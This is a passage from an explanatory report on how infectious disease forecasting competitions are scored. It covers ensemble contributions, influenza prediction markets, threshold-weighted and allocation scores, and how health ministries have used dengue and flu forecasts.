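| Model A | 110 | 180 | 15 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Model B | 112 | 178 | 17 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Model C | 80 | 230 | 25 | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| Actual admissions | 100 | 200 | | | |

The average of all three models has an error of only 2.3. A model's contribution is the amount by which this error grows when the model is left out. Model C is the least accurate but contributes by far the most, because it errs in the opposite direction from the other two. An organiser who dropped it for ranking last would raise the ensemble's error to 16.

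Models A and B are nearly identical, so removing either one makes little difference and both seem unimportant, but removing both would leave only model C, with an error of 25. Averaging each model's contribution over every possible smaller ensemble reduces this problem, but the result still depends on which other models entered. A high contribution also doesn't necessarily reflect insight. If the other models always forecast too low, one that always forecasts too high will look valuable until the others correct their bias.

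*modelimportance* (2026) describes free software that calculates such scores, so an organiser can publish them beside the usual ranking. Dudley and Eisenberg recommend publishing both, because rankings based only on individual accuracy encourage teams to make small improvements to familiar models. They sensibly add that a model should also beat a simple baseline.

#### A test on prediction markets

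Prediction markets are a source of forecasts from outside the usual teams. People trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price implies a probability. Traders can use local news and rumours that surveillance data lack, so their errors might differ from those of the models. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) tested this in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, using 16 weekly influenza markets on Polymarket between January and May 2026.

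The markets ranked at about the 17th percentile of FluSight's entries, and the FluSight ensemble beat them on every score. The researchers then looked for the mixture of market and ensemble forecasts that would have scored best. Under two of their three scoring rules, the best mixture gave the market no weight. Under the third, it gave the market 18% and improved the score by less than 1%. They chose these weights after seeing the outcomes, which could only favor the markets, but the markets still added almost nothing.

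Measles has no forecasting hub, so the markets' forecasts were compared with those of a simple time-series model fitted to past case counts. The model's logarithmic scores were about 34% better, and they beat the markets' scores in each of the four months tested.

The markets were also thin. A typical week's influenza market attracted $15,000 to $25,000 in trades, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 US presidential election. In the first influenza market, traders put nearly 8% of the probability on season totals that were impossible because they were below the number already reported. Well-informed traders with enough money at stake would have removed such errors quickly.

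Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's scores over its whole life, which could have helped or hurt the markets in the comparison with FluSight. They consider the comparison generous to the markets, because the average includes late prices that reflected newer data than the FluSight forecasts had. But it also includes any prices from before those forecasts, when traders knew less. The evidence covers one platform and part of one influenza season, and a market with more trading might do better.

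## What a good score does not say about usefulness

Scoring rules measure a forecast's accuracy, or how well it matched what happened. A forecast has value to a hospital manager if it leads to a better decision than the manager would have made without it. More accurate forecasts are usually more valuable, but two teams' forecasts can have the same score and differ greatly in value.

### Equal scores, unequal warnings

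For example, a hospital might be able to cope with 300 influenza admissions in the worst week of a season. Each season, two teams forecast whether peak weekly admissions will be low, moderate or above 300. The peak is low or moderate in the first four seasons, but overwhelms the hospital in the fifth.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct bin, seasons 1–4 | 80% | 45% |
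| Probability given to a peak above 300, seasons 1–4 | 5% | 10% |
| Probability given to a peak above 300, season 5 | 5% | 50% |
| Average logarithmic score | −0.78 | −0.78 |

Team A is much better at telling a low season from a moderate one, but this hospital can cope with either. If an extra ward costs $1 million to prepare and a large epidemic without it costs $5 million, preparing it saves money on average when the chance of a large epidemic is above 20%. A manager who follows Team A never prepares and loses $5 million in the fifth season, while one who follows Team B prepares once and spends $1 million. A clinic that hires temporary staff for moderate seasons might still prefer Team A, so which forecast is more useful depends on the user.

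### Why organisers can't score the epidemic years alone

An organiser who cares about large epidemics might score only the fifth season. Team B would then beat Team A, but a third team that gave 90% to a large epidemic every year would beat both:

| Average logarithmic score | Team A | Team B | Alarmist team |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five seasons | −0.78 | −0.78 | −2.42 |
| Season 5 only | −3.00 | −0.69 | −0.11 |

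In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that a worse forecaster can score better when only extreme outcomes are counted. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it exactly. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

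This happens because extreme outcomes are usually partly due to luck, which nobody can forecast. When the outcome is 2, the honest forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high.

Giving epidemic years extra weight has the same fault. If they count ten times as much as other years under the logarithmic score, a team that believes an epidemic has a 10% chance does best by reporting (10 × 0.1)/(10 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 53%. Grouping results by the forecast instead of the outcome, as a calibration check does, avoids this problem.

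The dilemma also affects how to interpret FluSight's worst weeks, such as the rise in late December 2025 that its ensemble missed. Even perfectly calibrated intervals miss some outcomes, and the misses tend to come when admissions change unusually fast. Those weeks alone therefore can't prove that the ensemble was overconfident. Its low coverage over the whole 2022–23 season is better evidence of overconfidence.

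### Scores that emphasise large epidemics

The accepted remedy is a threshold-weighted score. For each level from a chosen threshold up, such as 300, 301 and 302 admissions, the organiser takes the probability a team gave to passing that level and subtracts 1 if the outcome passed it or 0 if it didn't. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better. It is proper because it uses every season and penalises false alarms in quiet ones. At the 300 level alone, the average scores over the five seasons are 0.18 for Team A, 0.06 for Team B and 0.65 for the alarmist.

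In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a threshold-weighted score put the honest forecaster back ahead of the extremist, at 0.018 against 0.575 (lower is better). However, it barely separated the honest forecaster from one who knew nothing about each case and always gave the same forecast (0.019). They also compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that was best over the whole period scored worse than a simpler one in every comparison restricted to the most extreme tenth of quarters. Threshold weighting mostly restored it to first place.

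A very high threshold causes a different problem, because if no outcome passes it, the best score goes to the team that gave the least probability to a large epidemic. If one season in ten passes the threshold, there is a 66% chance that four test seasons include none that do, and a team that always gave zero probability to a large epidemic would then win. Simulation results are mixed on whether weighting makes it easier to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Lerch and colleagues found no consistent gain, while *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) found that threshold-weighted scores generally got better at this as the threshold rose, though some versions hardly did. An organiser with few seasons should publish a threshold-weighted score beside the ordinary one and choose a threshold that seasons pass fairly often.

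### Scoring the decision

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, propose judging a forecast by a decision based on it. For example, an official might use a forecast to divide a fixed supply of ventilators among states before the need is known. The allocation score is how many more patients go without than would have if the official had known the need in advance. Lower is better, and zero means that no other division would have helped more people.

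The best way to divide ventilators among states under a given forecast is to leave every state with the same probability of running short. If one state had a 30% chance of running short and another had 10%, a ventilator moved from the second to the first would be more likely to be used.

In one of the researchers' examples, with its numbers multiplied by 100, a team forecasts the need for ventilators in two states as exponential distributions with averages of 100 and 400. If there are 1,000 ventilators, the best division under this forecast is 200 and 800, which leaves each state with a 13.5% chance of running short. The need turns out to be 100 and 1,000. The second state is 200 short, but 100 patients would have gone without under any division, so the allocation score is the remaining 100.

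A team that forecast twice as many patients in both states would recommend the same division and get the same score. The allocation score rewards knowing how need will compare between places, while the weighted interval score (WIS) penalises errors in each state's number separately.

#### How the rankings changed

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to the US COVID-19 hub's forecasts during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They imagined a national supply of 15,000 units, with one unit needed for each new hospital admission on a given day. The table shows five of the ten models that forecast admissions for 3 January 2022, two weeks ahead.

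| Model | Allocation score | Place | Average WIS | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 1st | 133 | 4th |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 2nd | 159 | 5th |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 3rd | 91 | 1st |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 8th | 102 | 2nd |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 9th | 129 | 3rd |

CU-select's forecasts were too low, but they predicted relative need across states more accurately than JHUAPL-Bucky's. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the actual number in many states, but allocating units by them would have sent too many to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California.

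Across all ten models that week, the correlation between the WIS and allocation score rankings was only about 0.3. It was about 0.8 for the nine models that forecast all 13 weeks from late November to late February, so the choice of score mattered much less over a whole wave. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns still had the best WIS over those weeks but only the fourth-best allocation score.

Dividing the supply by population, which requires no forecast, gave an average score of 464 over the 13 weeks. Only the hub's main ensemble did better, at 389. Relying on any single model would have left more patients without supplies than allocating by population.

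The allocation decision was hypothetical and covered a single wave, and real needs don't match admissions one for one. The score also doesn't account for fairness between states. The teams had submitted 23 quantiles without knowing about the allocation score, and Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each forecast, which makes the score improper when applied afterwards. They suggest that organisers announce the score in advance and ask teams for recommended allocations at stated levels of supply.

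WIS can also be derived from decisions, since it is close to the average loss of many imaginary buyers who lose different amounts by buying too much or too little. But nobody chose its weights to match any health department's losses. For some uses, such as keeping the public informed, the loss from a forecast error may not be measurable.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

The allocation score covers resources for people who are already ill, such as beds and oxygen. Gerding and colleagues exclude vaccines because vaccination changes how many people fall ill, and then the outcome no longer tests the original forecast.

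Suppose a team gives a 90% chance that a city's dengue total will pass 5,000. The city responds by clearing mosquito breeding sites, and the total is 3,500. The team gets a log score of ln(0.1) = −2.30, while a rival that gave 40% gets ln(0.6) = −0.51. The first team ranks lower, even though it may have been right about the danger and prompted the action that averted it.

Twenty health districts in Mexico adopted a dengue warning system in 2017, and its alarms trigger early mosquito control. Benitez-Valladares, Kroeger and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks*, analysed 11 of the districts and found that nine had alarms with no outbreak afterwards. An ordinary score would count these alarms as errors, but the mosquito control could equally have prevented outbreaks in all nine districts. The forecasts and case counts alone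 are not enough to tell which.

Feedback can also raise the counts. An alert may prompt doctors to test for a disease and report more cases, which would favour teams that forecast high numbers.

For FluSight's main targets, feedback from the forecasts is probably small. Admissions one to three weeks ahead depend mostly on infections that have already happened or soon will, and a vaccine takes about two weeks to protect anyone. Opening a ward affects how well patients are treated but not how many arrive. Feedback would matter more for an autumn forecast that persuaded many people to get vaccinated. It could not affect the 2015 dengue competition, because the seasons being forecast were already over.

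Live dengue forecasts are more exposed to this problem, because mosquito control can start months before the peak. Brazil's competition collects forecasts at least 16 weeks ahead and gives them to the ministry that coordinates the national response. An organiser in that position should record where and when officials acted on the forecasts. Asking teams to forecast what would happen without extra action doesn't solve the problem, because nobody observes that outcome once officials have acted.

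### What health authorities have done with forecasts

LSHTM noted that the 2015 dengue competition had not led to routine forecasting in local policy. It attributes the broader gap between forecasting and policy partly to researchers choosing goals that decision-makers don't find useful. It adds that forecasts from mid-season onward come too late for much planning but can help mobilise emergency resources at short notice.

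The US CDC uses the FluSight ensemble in its public messages about the flu season. Evidence from local health departments is limited. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling in Public Health* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a survey of practitioners that ran throughout 2015 and received only 39 replies. Of the respondents, 25 knew that influenza forecasts existed and 18 used models of some kind in their work. People interested in models were probably more likely to reply, so the shares among all practitioners may have been lower.

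#### Brazil

Brazil's health ministry has commissioned dengue forecasts from Infodengue since 2023, starting before the first competition. *Como o Ministério da Saúde do Brasil integra modelos preditivos à vigilância* (Frutuoso, 2025) describes what followed that competition, which forecast 1.96 million cases in the 2024 epidemic (range 1.46 to 4.23 million). The ministry held a national planning meeting in October 2023, sent alerts to states and cities in November and opened a round-the-clock situation room in December. It also transferred R$256 million and trained instructors in clinical care for all 27 states.

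About 6.5 million probable cases followed, more than 50% above the top of the forecast range. Any scoring rule would penalize that forecast heavily. But it correctly predicted that cases would rise, and the preparations would have been useful in an epidemic of either size. Frutuoso, who coordinates the ministry's surveillance of mosquito-borne viruses, lists models as one consideration alongside others such as the circulating virus types and the share of buildings infested with mosquitoes.

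According to *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control*, Brazilian health authorities adopted the 2024 competition's ensembles to help plan for the 2025 season. The 2025 competition's report to Brazil's health ministry forecast 1.8 million dengue cases from October 2025 to September 2026. That December, the ministry cited the figure in an alert to health managers, *Nota Informativa Nº 12/2025-CGARB/DEDT/SVSA/MS* (2025). The ministry warned of an epidemic year, though one smaller than 2024, and recommended steps such as more home inspections and longer clinic hours.

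The text gave no range for the national total, and none of the recommendations depended on the number. Managers would probably have received much the same recommendations if the forecast had been one million or three million, so it is hard to see how the forecast affected decisions.

The season was far milder than forecast. The Ministério da Saúde's *Nota Informativa Nº 10/2026-CGARB/DEDT/SVSA/MS* (2026) counts 392,816 probable cases in the first 24 weeks of 2026, 73% fewer than in the same weeks of 2025. Adding the 162,542 cases from weeks 27 to 47 of 2025, some of which came before October, brings the total to about 555,000, less than a third of the forecast. This total leaves out some weeks, mostly in the quiet part of the year.

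Part of the gap may come from how cases were defined. Coelho describes the 1.8 million as probable cases. But the ministry treats Infodengue's forecast for 2027 as suspected cases, and expects health authorities to rule out 40% of them. If the same applied to the earlier forecast, the 1.8 million would become about 1.1 million probable cases, still roughly twice the number reported.

Mosquito control may have helped reduce the dengue total. Chikungunya, which the same mosquitoes spread, also fell, by 46%. Weather could explain both declines, and immunity left by the large epidemics of 2024 and 2025 could explain much of the fall in dengue. Nobody can say how much of the forecast's error, if any, was due to successful prevention rather than poor prediction.

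### Whether anyone has measured a better outcome

The ministry says that modelling has given all levels of government important help with preparation and response, but it offers no measurement of that help. This lack of measurement is typical. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, a review of 33 articles selected from more than 4,000, found no objective assessments of whether modelling had been useful, only practitioners' reflections.

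Other studies come close to measuring benefit but don't. Vietnam has run a dengue forecasting system called D-MOSS in all 63 provinces since 2019. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the system predicted whether cases would pass an outbreak threshold in four decision scenarios. At the best probability cut-offs, it was right 83% to 94% of the time. These figures measure how well officials could have decided, not what they did or whether fewer people fell ill. *Signalling disease outbreaks* (Stahl, Butenschön and colleagues, 2015) studied the cost-effectiveness of dengue warnings in Brazil, but used a decision model instead of observed results.

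No study appears to show that a forecasting competition reduced illness or deaths. A convincing study would need a comparison group. For example, a ministry could randomly choose which cities receive forecasts and help acting on them in the first year, then extend the programme to the rest in the second. Deaths per case would be a useful measure, because better-prepared hospitals can save patients even if the number of infections stays the same. The help may matter as much as the forecast. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* found that policymakers could act on forecasts most easily when an expert interpreted them and when the decision was a yes-or-no choice or a choice between scenarios.
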